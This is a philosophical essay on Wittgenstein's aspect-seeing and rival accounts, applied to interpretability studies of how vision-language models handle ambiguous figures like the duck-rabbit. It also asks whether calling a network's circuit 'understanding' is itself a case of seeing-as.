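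Seeing some aspects of a figure takes almost no prior knowledge or skill. Wittgenstein's "double cross" can be seen as a white cross on a black ground or a black cross on a white one, and a child too young to talk could point to each cross in turn. Seeing the duck-rabbit both ways requires knowing what ducks and rabbits look like. Seeing a plain triangle as an object that has fallen over takes imagination. Only someone who can already use the words "apex" and "base" can see first one corner of the triangle as its apex and then another.

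Wittgenstein says that this last experience is based on "the mastery of a technique". He admits that this is odd, since nobody has to learn anything to have toothache, and concludes that "experience" has a different though related meaning here.

Giardino and Wöpking (2019), in *Aspect seeing and mathematical representations*, give an example from geometry. Draw a square with sides of length a + b, and inside it a tilted square with sides of length c, so that four right-angled triangles fill the corners. Seen as one large square, the figure has the area (a + b)². Seen as a tilted square with four triangles around it, it has the area c² + 4 × ½ab. Since these are the same area,

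a² + 2ab + b² = c² + 2ab, and therefore a² + b² = c².

This is Pythagoras's theorem. With a = 3 and b = 4, the large square has an area of 49, the triangles take up 24, and the remaining 25 is the square of the longest side. A pupil could copy the diagram perfectly without noticing that it divides this way.

Giardino and Wöpking argue that what people see in a figure affects what they do with it. They cite William Lycan's point that someone asked to draw the duck-rabbit's animal in another position will not give it both long ears and webbed feet. But this doesn't show that the figure has to *look* different to the person using it. A pupil could learn to calculate the area in two ways and follow the proof without any sense that the diagram had changed.

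### Aspect-blindness and meaning-blindness

Wittgenstein imagines people who are always like that pupil and calls them *aspect-blind*. An aspect-blind man has normal eyesight. Asked to pick out the figures that contain a black cross, he picks out the double cross, and he can also find the white cross in it. But he never exclaims "Now it's a black cross on a white ground!", because the figure never switches from one aspect to the other for him. He can recognise a line drawing as a representation of a cube, much as an engineer reads a blueprint. Wittgenstein leaves open whether the man would also miss the likeness between two faces, and compares his condition to lacking a musical ear.

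Dinishak distinguishes two conditions the description might fit. In one, a person can see the duck and can see the rabbit, but never experiences the change between them. In the other, no aspect ever lights up, so a well-known puzzle picture of a Dalmatian remains a mass of splotches. Neither condition makes the person see anything incorrectly.

The aspect-blind man could correctly name everything an ambiguous drawing could depict without seeing it as any of those things. People who distinguish representing from understanding have a similar distinction in mind, but it may not be the same one. If the man can explain how the duck's bill serves as the rabbit's ears, he has grasped a connection that he can apply to new drawings. He seems to understand the duck-rabbit in every sense that doesn't require a particular experience.

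His condition may be detectable, because Wittgenstein thinks seeing-as appears in "fine shades of behaviour". Suppose people glimpse a silhouette of an animal with an arrow through its neck and then draw it. Those who saw a pierced animal may draw badly, but they will not make certain mistakes, such as misaligning the two visible pieces of the arrow. A man who has to work out that the pieces belong together could easily make that mistake. He might do as well as everyone else given plenty of time, so an untimed labelling test would be a poor way to find him.

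Psychologists have measured related differences between real people. Dinishak cites studies in which bilingual children were better than other children at reversing ambiguous figures, possibly because they think more flexibly. Autistic people also seem to reverse such figures at different rates from other people, though researchers disagree about why.

Wittgenstein thinks aspect-blindness matters because of its connection with words. Most people can say "till" and mean it as a verb, and most find that a word becomes mere sound when they repeat it ten times. Philosophers call someone who has no such experiences *meaning-blind*. Such a person could still follow instructions. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, two people agree to use "tower" as a code word for the bank. When one says "Now go to the tower", the other goes to the bank, even though the word still feels strange in this use. He understands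 the order without experiencing the word as meaning "bank".

Wittgenstein therefore denies that meaning something by a word is an experience, any more than intending something is. The meaning-blind would lack an attachment to their words. Other people show this attachment when they reject one word after another because it "isn't right yet", often without being able to say why. A meaning-blind person would probably have little trouble with directions to the bank, but more with choosing words for a poem.

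### Köhler and the organisation of what people see

Wittgenstein was partly responding to Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, whose book on the subject appeared in 1929. Köhler's opponents held that visual experience consists of sensations that correspond point by point to the stimulation of the retina. The duck-rabbit casts the same pattern on the retina before and after the switch, so they had to say that only the viewer's interpretation changes. Köhler replied that people also see how things are organised, meaning which parts belong together and which region stands out from its background.

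The best evidence for this comes from pictures such as Edgar Rubin's vase, which can also look like two faces in profile. Eilan describes an experiment in which Rubin showed people ambiguous pictures and then asked them to recognise the shapes of the separate regions. They easily recognised the regions they had seen as figures, but failed completely with those they had seen as background. Apparently, they had seen the outline as the edge of only one region. If they had seen both shapes and interpreted the picture afterwards, they should have recognised some of the background shapes too.

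Köhler went further and claimed that each switch presents the viewer with a new visual object, first one real form and then another. On a map, someone might see Italy with the sea as background, and then see the sea as an unfamiliar object with Italy as part of the background. Wittgenstein objects that the viewer can see that it is the same map, so Köhler has explained why everything seems to change by denying that anything stays the same. He also argues that organisation can't be the same kind of property as colour and shape. One object can't have two shapes at once, so Köhler would need an inner picture that changes while the map does not, which Wittgenstein calls a "chimera".

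Eilan replies on Köhler's behalf that the double cross must already have looked one way or the other before the viewer noticed any change, and that a distinction between two uses of "see" doesn't explain that earlier difference. She thinks Wittgenstein never settled on an answer. Her own answer is that the organisation comes from an activity. When people attend to an object, their visual system assigns each border to one side or the other, which affects their experience without adding a property to the drawing. Because they are unaware of this activity, they mistake its result for a change in the object.

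### Baz and the experience of an aspect

In *Wittgenstein on Aspect Perception*, Baz argues against identifying aspects with concepts, as he thinks P. F. Strawson and Richard Wollheim do. If he is right, the switch can't be explained just by saying that the woman stops applying the concept "rabbit" to the drawing and starts applying "duck", natural as that explanation is. The concept "duck" is general, so it applies to any number of ducks, and people can think about ducks when none are in view. The aspect is part of how this particular drawing looks, and nobody can separate it from the drawing in that way. The case of the aspect-blind man supports Baz, because the man applies both concepts correctly and still never sees the change.

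Baz also thinks that aspects can only dawn. He rejects Stephen Mulhall's influential view that people see aspects continuously whenever they perceive anything. Wittgenstein's use of the phrase "continuous seeing" counts against Baz's view as a reading of the text. But the remark about cutlery supports Baz, since it suggests that ordinary perception is not seeing-as.

On Baz's account, an aspect is neither an objective feature of the world nor something private. If a woman tells a friend on the telephone that there is a knife on the table, she gives information the friend lacks. But if she says "Look, he has his father's smile" to someone beside her, that person can already see the face as well as she can. She is inviting them to see the resemblance too, and the invitation may fail. Baz compares this to Kant's account of beauty, in which people call on one another to find a thing beautiful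 without being able to prove that it is.

### Hanson and Kuhn on observation in science

Norwood Russell Hanson used seeing-as to argue that all observation depends on what the observer already knows or believes. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), he imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho believes the sun goes round the earth, and Kepler believes the earth turns. Their eyes receive the same light, and in one sense they see the same thing. In another sense, Hanson argued, Tycho sees the sun begin its daily journey while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from it. He denied that they first see a neutral bright disc and then interpret it.

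Thomas Kuhn applied the idea to communities in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), comparing a scientific revolution to the switch from duck to rabbit. An Aristotelian looked at a swinging stone and saw a heavy body struggling to reach its resting place, whereas Galileo saw a pendulum that could repeat almost the same motion indefinitely. Kuhn also discussed an experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some with the wrong colours, such as a red six of spades. At first most people confidently identified the wrongly coloured cards as normal ones. This is good evidence that expectations affect what people report, but it doesn't show whether the red spade looked black to them or they only guessed that it was.

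Kuhn recognised limits to the comparison with the duck-rabbit. People looking at the drawing can switch between the duck and the rabbit, and can look at just the lines to check that the drawing has not changed. Scientists usually cannot do either. He added that scientists simply see a thing, rather than seeing it *as* something else, which agrees with what Wittgenstein says about cutlery.

The double cross is harder to fit with Hanson's view, since a child who cannot yet talk could react to both of its aspects. In *Ambiguous figures and representationalism*, Orlandi argues that changes of aspect do not require sophisticated concepts. Someone who agrees with Hanson can answer that an infant's simple expectations also count as concepts, but this makes the claim that concepts shape all observation much weaker.

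### Nanay and attention

Bence Nanay's explanation is part of a debate about whether the character of an experience depends entirely on its content, which he takes to be the properties that the experience attributes to the scene. Critics offer pairs of experiences that seem to have the same content but feel different because the person's attention has moved. In *Attention and perceptual content*, Nanay replies that the content also differs, because attention makes it more determinate, in the way that "scarlet" is more determinate than "red". Someone who glances at a scarf may see it only as red, then see it as scarlet when they attend to its colour.

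Nanay (2011), in *Ambiguous figures, attention, and perceptual content*, extends this to figures such as the duck-rabbit. Attending to different parts of the figure changes how a viewer represents their properties. For example, a person who sees the rabbit is likely to attend to the exact shape of the small notch on the right of the drawing, because it is the rabbit's mouth. For a person who sees the duck, the notch is an unimportant dent in the back of the head.

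One difficulty is that the switch may cause the change in attention instead of resulting from it. Giardino and Wöpking quote the vision scientist Stephen Palmer, who thinks the figure is more likely to draw attention than to be determined by it. The experiments that Eilan cites show that attention does have some influence on which region people see as the figure. Baylis and Driver found in 1995 that people who deliberately attended to a region were more likely to see it as the figure, but a cue that only caught their attention had no such effect. Later researchers found that a cue could have this effect if it appeared inside the picture.

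Even if attention can start a switch, the switch may involve more than attention. The aspect-blind man can look closely at the notch and then at the bill. On Nanay's account, this makes his experience more determinate at the bill and less so at the notch. But he still doesn't see a rabbit turn into a duck.

### What each account requires of a system

The accounts set different conditions for saying that any system, living or artificial, sees one thing as another.

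| Account | What the system needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Wittgenstein | The skills that the aspect depends on, and reactions that change with it | Naming both animals correctly |
| Köhler | Different organisations of the visual field for the same input | Different labels for a field with one fixed organisation |
| Baz | An experience in which the thing takes on a new look | Applying the concept "duck" |
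| Hanson and Kuhn | Knowledge or expectations that shape what it observes | Recording the light that reaches it |
| Nanay | Attention that changes how determinately it represents properties | The same content before and after attention shifts |

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes both pictures and text as input. If such a model says that the duck-rabbit could be a duck or a rabbit, it has done no more than the aspect-blind man can do. Köhler's condition could be tested by looking inside the model to see whether the same picture can produce two different internal states, and whether each state assigns the parts of the drawing to a different animal. Researchers have begun to run such experiments. Nanay's condition also concerns internal states, but the mechanism engineers call "attention" only controls how much one part of the input affects the processing of another. Someone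 would have to show that it also makes the model's representation of a property more determinate. Hanson's condition is probably the easiest to meet, because training affects everything a network computes from a picture. Baz's is the hardest to test, because it requires experience.

Wittgenstein would ask what a discovery about internal processes had to do with the original question. He imagines physiologists finding that people's eyes follow one path over a figure when they see one aspect, and a different path when they see the other. People could choose to adopt this as a new criterion for seeing-as, but it would not tell them what they had meant by the term before. Eilan thinks Wittgenstein might have been more receptive to modern theories of how the brain processes information, because they use terms such as "representing" and "comparing", which at least appear to be psychological.

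A model that named both animals while its internal state for the drawing never changed would resemble the aspect-blind man. A model that switched between two states, one connected to its features for ducks and the other to its features for rabbits, would come much closer to meeting Köhler's condition, but Baz could still deny that anything had dawned on it.

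## Ambiguous pictures inside vision-language models

A vision-language model that names both animals in the duck-rabbit may still have only one internal state for the drawing. To find out, researchers have to examine both the model's image encoder, which turns the picture into activations, and its language model, which turns those activations into a caption.

LLaVA-1.5, an open model that several researchers have studied, takes a picture of 336 × 336 pixels. Its encoder, CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, divides the picture into 24 × 24 = 576 patches and computes an activation for each. A small connecting network converts these activations into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model processes them together with the user's question and computes a probability for every next word or piece of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text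 and repeats the process until the caption is complete. The encoder never receives the question, so a different question about the same picture can change the caption but not the encoder's activations.

### What models and people report

Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, tested twelve models on 29 pictures with more than one reading. Most models strongly preferred one reading, which for the duck-rabbit was usually the duck. Changing the brightness or tint made little difference, rotating the picture made more, and changing the wording of the question had the largest effect. Two versions of BLIP-2, trained on the same pictures and captions but containing different language models, had almost opposite preferences for some pictures. Most models kept similar preferences even when the researchers increased the tint until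 the picture was a single flat colour, so those preferences cannot depend on how the models process the drawing.

The same researchers found that models and people often preferred different readings, but for most of the pictures they had asked only three people. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, made a more careful comparison, using image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories and write no captions. They generated 300 pictures from blended instructions,

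instruction = (1 − m) × "a duck" + m × "a rabbit",

where each phrase stands for the list of numbers that represents it in the image generator, and m ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit". The boundary is the value of m at which a viewer chooses "rabbit" half the time. On average it was between 0.47 and 0.49 for people, depending on the generator's settings, and between 0.36 and 0.46 for the eight classifiers. The classifiers therefore needed less rabbit in the mixture before they preferred "rabbit". Blends of an elephant and a rabbit gave a similar but smaller difference.

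The available categories may explain part of this gap. The classifiers had "drake" and "red-breasted merganser" but no general category for ducks, so a picture could look like a duck to a person without fitting either one well. A blend also differs from the duck-rabbit, because an animal with some features of each might not look like a whole duck at one moment and a whole rabbit at the next. Hu and colleagues measured where viewers place the boundary between two categories, not whether they see one picture in two ways.

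### Duck and rabbit features active together

Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, looked inside the encoder of a later model, LLaVA-1.6. The study began with 40 captions for each of 83 pictures. For 38 pictures, the model clearly favoured one reading. For another ten, at least 95 percent of the captions named neither reading; one caption called an ambiguous cube "a wireframe drawing of a cube". When asked to choose between the two readings, such as whether the cube was viewed from above or from below, the model picked one for all ten pictures.

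Agate treats the answer to the open question as a report of what the model sees, and the forced choice as a report of what it sees the picture as. It offers the gap between the two reports as a way to study seeing-as without claiming that the model has experiences. But the two questions call for different kinds of answer. The aspect-blind man could still pick one of two answers, and a woman who sees the cube from above may well describe it only as a drawing of a cube.

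The internal evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder that Agate trained on the encoder's activations. For each type of ambiguous picture, the study used control pictures that clearly showed only one reading, such as 26 of ducks and 27 of rabbits. It selected 15 features more active on the ducks and 15 more active on the rabbits, then measured each set's average activity on the ambiguous pictures. Both sets counted as active on 50 of the 69 pictures tested.

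| Type of picture | Both sets active |
|---|---|
| Duck or rabbit | 12 of 12 |
| Cube seen from above or below | 13 of 14 |
| Young or old woman | 7 of 8 |
| Face hidden in a landscape | 10 of 15 |
| Two faces or a vase | 7 of 16 |
| Staircase seen from above or below | 1 of 4 |

These figures depend heavily on the threshold for "active". The duck features counted as active if they exceeded their median activity on the 27 rabbit controls. By the definition of a median, they exceed it on 13 of those controls. The rabbit features would be active on nearly all of those 13, since Agate chose the rabbit features for telling rabbits from ducks. So the test would report both animals in nearly half of the pictures that show only a rabbit.

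The 50 out of 69 should therefore be compared with about 34, not zero. The result for the duck-rabbit is still well above that level, although the 12 pictures are versions of the same figure, not independent tests. The result for faces and vases is slightly below it. Style could also have affected the results, because the duck and rabbit controls were generated scenes in ponds and fields, while the classic ambiguous figures are drawings. A threshold that only one control in twenty exceeded would give much stronger evidence. Agate acknowledges that the study lacks comparisons with randomly chosen features and shuffled labels, and that it covers only one model and one autoencoder.

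### Steering the caption

If the encoder provides evidence for both animals, strengthening the rabbit features might change the caption. Agate added the average direction of the 15 rabbit features to the encoder's activations at six strengths, and counted a result only if the caption remained fluent. Without steering, 11 of the 12 captions for the duck-rabbit named a duck. At the greatest strength, 4 of the 12 named a rabbit, but 2 already did at the weakest strength, so a 32-fold increase added only two more. For the hidden faces, steering towards the face raised the share of captions that mentioned it from 30 to 60 percent. Steering towards the landscape left the share that mentioned the landscape unchanged at 50 percent.

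The drawing of the woman gave a different result. None of its seven versions produced a caption that committed to "young" or "old", in either direction or at any strength. At the greatest strength, one caption mentioned an exaggerated eyelash and a large hair ornament, so the intervention affected what the language model wrote. Agate concludes that the model commits to one reading after the encoder.

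That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. A caption need not mention a woman's age, so "a stylized illustration of a woman's face" may only reflect what captions usually contain. Steering the model while asking it whether the woman is young or old would have been a better test. The paper also classifies these pictures inconsistently. Its abstract puts them in the group for which forced choices split about evenly, but in its detailed results only the three cubes are in that group, and the model usually favoured one answer for the women. Agate did not steer the cubes, so it did not directly test the claim that captions for evenly split pictures are hard to change by steering.

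Agate also describes an intervention by Ma and colleagues (2026), who created AmbiBench, a collection of 2,238 ambiguous images. They amplified certain attention heads, which they call perceptual-switch heads, in a small model, InternVL3-2B, and its accuracy rose from 29 to 42 percent. This increase may not mean that the heads switch the model from one reading to another, as their name suggests. *AmbiBench Metadata*, the description published with the data, gives "duck; rabbit" as an example of a correct answer for a picture with two readings, so a model can score higher by listing both animals, which the aspect-blind man could also do. The collection also includes camouflage and colour illusions, where higher accuracy may have nothing to do with alternating between readings.

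### One animal at a time

*(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models, like people, report only one animal at a time, and what influences which one they report. The researchers studied five models of the LLaVA family closely and ran a smaller set of tests on four others. Because models may have seen the famous duck-rabbit drawing in training, the researchers also generated 50 new pictures that look like a duck in one position and like a rabbit after a quarter turn. Another AI model checked the two readings but no people did, so it is uncertain how ambiguous the pictures look to people at the angles in between.

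The researchers asked the models to list every animal in the picture, began the answer with "I see a", and measured how probable "bird" or "rabbit" was as the next word. With the classic drawing upright, the duck was more likely in the LLaVA models, but a slight rotation made the rabbit more likely. Between 37 and 44 of the 50 new pictures, depending on the model, had a clear angle at which the more likely animal changed. A red circle near the duck's beak favoured the duck, and one near the rabbit's mouth favoured the rabbit. In the LLaVA models, this pattern resembled a map of where people look when they see each animal. It was less consistent in the other four models, perhaps because the LLaVA models share an encoder known to respond to red circles.

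Adding the hint "It's Easter" or "It starts with 'r'" also made the answer "rabbit" more likely. To check that a model was not just repeating the hint, Takatsuki and colleagues gave the same hints with pictures that showed only the other animal. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, first-letter hints raised the probability of the suggested animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 for ambiguous pictures, but only to between 0.03 and 0.05 for pictures that did not show it. When the picture showed only a rabbit and the hint was the letter "d", the model's answers shifted towards "deer", "dog" and "donkey" rather than "duck". The hint therefore needed some support from the picture. Another model, SmolVLM, hardly responded to hints.

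The researchers then examined the most probable continuations of "I see a" and added up the probability of those that named more than one animal. They also asked the models how many objects were in the picture. The table gives the range across the five LLaVA models, with the generated pictures turned to the angle where each model was most evenly divided.

| Picture | Probability of answering "1" | Share naming several animals |
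|---|---|---|
| Classic duck-rabbit | 0.88–0.99 | 0–7% |
| Generated duck-rabbits | 0.88–0.99 | 0–12% |
| A duck and a rabbit side by side | 0.00–0.03 | 98–100% |
| Raven-bear, three models | 0.18–0.60 | 43–51% |
| Raven-bear, two models | 0.84–0.94 | 0% |

When the picture showed both animals, the models listed both without difficulty, although the phrase "I see a" might seem to favour a single animal. In the raven-bear picture, one animal forms the background of the other, so the picture is easier to take as two things. The models that tended to count two objects in it also tended to name two animals. This comparison rests on one picture and five closely related models, so it is only suggestive.

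Adding a sentence can make some models less likely to name only one animal. When the researchers added "There are two animals", two of the LLaVA models gave 37 to 56 percent of the probability to answers with several animals, though three of the four models outside the LLaVA family hardly changed. Models may also settle on one answer for reasons that have little to do with ambiguous figures. In *Looking Beyond the One*, Chen, Zou and colleagues note that systems for answering questions about pictures typically commit to one interpretation even when the question could refer to several parts of the picture, such as "What colour is the car?" when there are two cars.

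### How pictures and words change the report

To see how these effects arise, Takatsuki and colleagues examined the 32-layer language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B. The scores for "bird" and "rabbit" both rise from about layer 20 and compete until the final output. Some attention heads attend mainly to parts of the drawing that suggest a bird, and others to parts that suggest a rabbit. When the researchers decoded the activation at each image patch into its highest-scoring word, some patches gave "bird" and others "rabbit". Setting the activations of the "rabbit" patches to zero reduced the probability of "rabbit" almost to zero, and doing the same to the "bird" patches had the same effect on "bird". The model therefore uses the information in these patches rather than merely containing it.

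This supports Agate's claim that evidence for both animals survives the encoder, and it is better evidence than the feature counts because it includes an intervention. It also suggests a simpler reading of those counts. Agate averaged each feature over the whole picture, so both sets of features could be active because one patch looks like a beak and another like a rabbit's mouth. The encoder would then contain clues to two animals without having organised the whole drawing as either.

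Rotation and red circles appear to work by changing the balance of clues. As the number of "bird" patches rose relative to "rabbit" patches, the final answer broadly moved towards the bird. Verbal hints affected the answer mostly through the processing of the text itself, although the researchers had expected them to make the model draw on other parts of the picture. An attention head compares a query, which is a vector computed from the text, with a vector from each image patch, and draws more from the patches that match best. The researchers took a run with a useful hint and replaced its queries to the image with those from a run with a useless one, "It starts with 'x'". If the hint worked by redirecting attention, this should have removed most of its effect, but the change in queries accounted for only about 3 percent of it. Information from the hint reached the end of the text mainly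 in layers 15 to 20.

To test the link with counting, Takatsuki and colleagues copied activations from a picture of two animals into an ambiguous picture, one patch at a time. They checked whether this made the model more likely to count "2" and to write "and" after the name of the first animal. A few patches had a large effect on both, and most of these were not the ones that favoured "bird" or "rabbit". The researchers conclude that counting objects and naming a single animal have a common causal basis. However, the copied patch comes from a picture with two animals, and that information alone could make both "2" and "and" more likely, even if the model doesn't count first and then decide how many animals to name. In one of the five models, some patches affected "and" but had little effect on the count, so something other than the count must also play a part.

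### Which requirements the experiments test

Rotating a picture or adding a red circle changes the picture itself, so those experiments can show what evidence a model responds to, but not whether it can interpret one unchanged drawing in two ways. Verbal hints are a better test because they do not change the picture.

Köhler's account requires the same drawing to be organised in two ways, and none of these experiments found that inside a model. The encoder of a LLaVA model produces the same activations whatever the question is. The language model receives the picture before the question, and each position in it can use information only from earlier positions. "It's Easter" therefore cannot alter the activations at the image patches in any layer. The hint changes only how the model uses those activations when it answers, which amounts to attaching different labels to a picture with one fixed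 organisation. A model that received the hint first might behave differently, and researchers could check whether its "bird" patches became "rabbit" patches.

Agate also relates the experiments to Hanson and Kuhn, arguing that the language model is where theory influences observation, because changing the question changes the report but not the encoder's activations. In LLaVA the question cannot affect those activations, since the encoder never receives it. Agate's argument also fits Hanson poorly, because a fixed encoding followed by a separate stage of interpretation is close to the two-step account he rejected. Hanson's followers could better argue that human concepts influenced the encoder's activations before anyone asked a question, because CLIP learned from captions that people wrote.

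A red circle near the mouth favours the rabbit, as we would expect from Nanay's account, but nobody measured whether the model represented the shape of the mouth more precisely. Wittgenstein's fine shades of behaviour are also largely untested, because nearly all the results concern which animal a model names. To test them, researchers could ask a model that has just answered "rabbit" which way the animal is facing, or have it draw the same animal running, and check whether its responses fit a rabbit.

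*Portraits, Facial Perception, and Aspect-Seeing* (Vrahimis, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that even good results would be enough. Vrahimis compares an artist's portrait with an image made by a machine that simulates how the brain perceives faces. The artist can see the same pattern both as shapes and colours and as a face with an expression, and uses this ability to make the portrait. Vrahimis argues that the machine's process does not involve this ability. He admits that the difference is harder to find from the viewer's side, and thinks that AI can mimic, but not exactly reproduce, the way a portrait conveys the artist's reflection on seeing the sitter.

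The experiments address part of this argument. LLaVA's captions sometimes describe a picture as a line drawing, and its answers sometimes say what the drawing depicts, so one model can produce both kinds of description. Researchers could also test whether it uses both in a single task, such as adjusting a line to make a face look sadder. If Vrahimis means an ability of this kind, a machine might turn out to have it. But success at the task would not answer his argument if he means that the artist experiences the face in two ways. Agate makes no claim about experiences of this kind, and Takatsuki and colleagues warn against inferring such experiences from similar reports.

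People who keep looking at the duck-rabbit also find that it changes by itself. Nothing comparable happens in these models. Given the same picture and question, a LLaVA model computes the same probabilities for its first word every time. If one caption begins with a duck and another with a rabbit, the program has sampled differently from those probabilities, but the model has processed the picture the same way both times. Takatsuki and colleagues make a similar point that when a model is told to look again, a new answer may come from reprocessing the same fixed activations.

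Newer models that crop or enlarge parts of a picture while they reason would allow a closer comparison with people, because they can collect new evidence as a person does by moving their eyes. Takatsuki and colleagues suggest one called DeepEyes. Researchers would still have to check that a model that reports seeing the picture differently has looked at it again. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, by Shi, Yang and colleagues, introduces a suitable test, which replaces the picture with a similar one after the model has reasoned about it and checks whether the model detects the replacement. If a model passed that test and switched between duck and rabbit without prompting, it would share the most familiar feature of human seeing-as. It would remain an open question whether the model experienced the switch, as Baz's account requires.

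## Whether calling a state understanding is itself seeing-as

A researcher may also see one model in two ways. Ruth and Omar agree about every weight in the network that adds on a 113-hour clock, but only Ruth thinks it understands this kind of addition. Suppose Omar looks again at a plot of the network's activations, in which the numbers lie on circles, and suddenly sees the network as understanding this kind of addition. He has run no new experiment and cannot name any fact he has learned. Perhaps he has noticed an aspect, and the circuit looks different because he now sees how it relates to other cases, such as a child who has learned to tell the time.

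This proposal extends what philosophers have written about drawings, faces and religious belief. They did not discuss circuits in neural networks.

Wittgenstein wrote that when an aspect dawns, a person perceives "an internal relation" between the object and other objects. An internal relation holds because of what the things are. For example, sky blue is lighter than navy blue wherever the two samples lie, whereas one sample lies on top of the other only because somebody put it there. If Omar has noticed an internal relation between the circuit and the child, a description of the right child might have helped him see it sooner, but measuring the network again would not have, because the relation follows from things he already knew about both.

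### Wisdom's garden

John Wisdom, a Cambridge philosopher who attended Wittgenstein's classes in the 1930s, described a similar disagreement in his essay "Gods" (1944), in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Unseen Gardener* (2011). Two people return to their long-neglected garden and find a few old plants thriving among the weeds. One thinks a gardener has been coming. When no neighbour has seen anyone, he suggests that the gardener works at night, and later that the gardener is invisible. The other replies that anyone who cared about the plants would have pulled up the weeds. They search the garden, finding some signs of care and some of neglect or even malice, and study what happens to gardens that nobody tends. In the end they know the same facts and expect the same results from any further search, but they still disagree about the gardener.

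In Antony Flew's version of the gardener story, in *Theology and Falsification* (Flew, 1968), two explorers guard a jungle clearing with an electric fence and bloodhounds to check whether a gardener tends it. The believer starts with a claim that the fence could test, then gives up whatever the tests count against. Flew asks how a gardener this elusive differs from no gardener at all. Ruth would be in the believer's position if she predicted that her network would quickly learn a 109-hour clock, saw it fail, and insisted that the failure made no difference to whether it understood.

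Wisdom thought that people who agree about the facts can still argue reasonably. He compared them to lawyers who agree that a man gave signed blank cheques to a clerk he had long trusted, but disagree about whether the man took reasonable care. Each lawyer cites other cases. Strong Reading's *Wisdom* (2010) explains that the reasons in such an argument share the weight like the legs of a chair, unlike the links of a chain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Wisdom (1904-1993)* describes the method as connecting and disconnecting cases.

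Ruth could use this method by describing a girl who works out the time three hours after ten o'clock by picturing the hour hand making a quarter turn. The girl cannot state a rule, and a 100-hour clock would baffle her, but most people would say she understands how the hours go round. Omar had given both failings as reasons to deny that the network understands, so he must now deny that the girl understands or find another difference between them. He might answer that she knows ten o'clock is bedtime, while the network's numbers don't stand for actual hours. Ruth could then ask about a mathematician who adds on a 113-hour clock without using it to tell the time.

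The girl can be imaginary, because Ruth is asking Omar to apply the word consistently rather than predicting what the network will do. *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument* discusses arguments of this type as *a priori analogies*, which depend on concepts and criteria but are not deductive.

Wisdom also expected people to discover reasons they hadn't known they had. Omar might realise that he resists the word mainly because he dislikes the companies that sell AI systems, and Ruth might realise that she is attached to a circuit she spent two years finding. Neither reason bears on whether the network resembles the girl.

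According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wisdom denied that religious claims merely express an attitude or a decision, and thought they call for a new grasp of the facts. Rakhmanin (2022), in *John Wisdom's Philosophy of Religion and Philosophical Theology in the Early Wittgensteinianism*, adds that Wisdom was unsure whether real language strictly separates statements that are true by meaning from statements that depend on experience. So Wisdom would have had little reason to accept that Ruth and Omar must be arguing either about the network or about a word.

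### Trying out a concept

Agam-Segal (2012), in *Reflecting on Language from "Sideways-on"*, argues that seeing an aspect is a way of trying out a concept without committing to it. A doctor who recognises malaria has made a judgement, and someone who prints the duck-rabbit on a sign to announce that duck-hunting season is open has, in effect, made one too. But a person who merely sees the duck in the drawing can drop the concept a moment later. Agam-Segal calls seeing an aspect *preparatory* when the person is looking for the best way to think about something and might adopt the concept for regular use.

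In one of Agam-Segal's examples, people know what happened to a dying patient but can't decide whether to call it murder or mercy. A patient's remark that anyone who kept a pet in this condition would be prosecuted can make them feel, for a while, what it would be like to regard the death as merciful. The experience doesn't prove anything, but Agam-Segal thinks it can give them a reason for their choice. The facts still limit that choice, just as nobody could reasonably take the duck-rabbit for a zebra.

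A researcher wondering whether to say that a circuit understands addition may be doing something similar. She can ask whether it would make sense to correct the network by giving it a reason, and whether a wrong answer would be a misunderstanding or only a fault. She may decide to use the word if these questions seem natural, but if they seem absurd, she has a reason to describe the circuit in other terms.

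In *non-preparatory* cases, people apply a concept that they do not intend to adopt. Someone who calls a melody pensive does not think it has a mind. An engineer who says that a model "wants" to close its brackets may be speaking in the same way, and reading the remark as a finding would be a mistake.

Many reports about models involve neither kind of seeing-as. Templeton and colleagues' passing reference to "the model's understanding of bugs in code" looks like a routine use of the word. The proposal fits cases where someone hesitates over the word or changes their mind about it, but it explains little about habitual use.

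Even then, the experience may differ from seeing the duck. Omar had a plot that could look different, but most circuits are long lists of connections. Agam-Segal (2015), in *Aspect-Perception as a Philosophical Method*, recognises a similar difficulty about people who are suddenly struck by the thought that a gay couple's relationship is a marriage, and argues that such realisations often involve a kind of aspect-experience. Agam-Segal also describes a student who could not eat fish for a while after a trip to the beach because it had struck her that she had been the fish's guest, though few people would take her experience as evidence that she had been.

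### Descriptions that do not fit equally well

Someone who sees a duck in the duck-rabbit drawing and someone who sees a rabbit are equally right, but competing descriptions of a network are seldom equally good. In Othello-GPT, predictions based on the model's internal representation of the board were far better than predictions that ignored it. If "understanding" is also a description that can improve predictions, researchers should test whether it does, and comparisons with children are irrelevant.

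This objection is right about everything the word leads people to expect, because experiments can test those expectations. But Ruth and Omar already agree on describing the circuit as a rotation, and they derive the same predictions from that description. The proposal applies only to their remaining disagreement, where neither predicts better than the other.

This reply leaves the proposal with a narrow scope. Wisdom's pair had learned all they could about the garden, and researchers have come close to that with a few very small networks. They are nowhere near it with Claude 3 Sonnet, so people still have evidence to gather when they disagree about whether that model understands what the Golden Gate Bridge is.

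### Features in random transformers

Wisdom's believer can accuse the other person of blindness, and the other can accuse him of seeing what isn't there. Interpretability researchers have good reason to worry about the second mistake. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Such a model has learned nothing, yet many of its features looked about as interpretable as those of a trained model.

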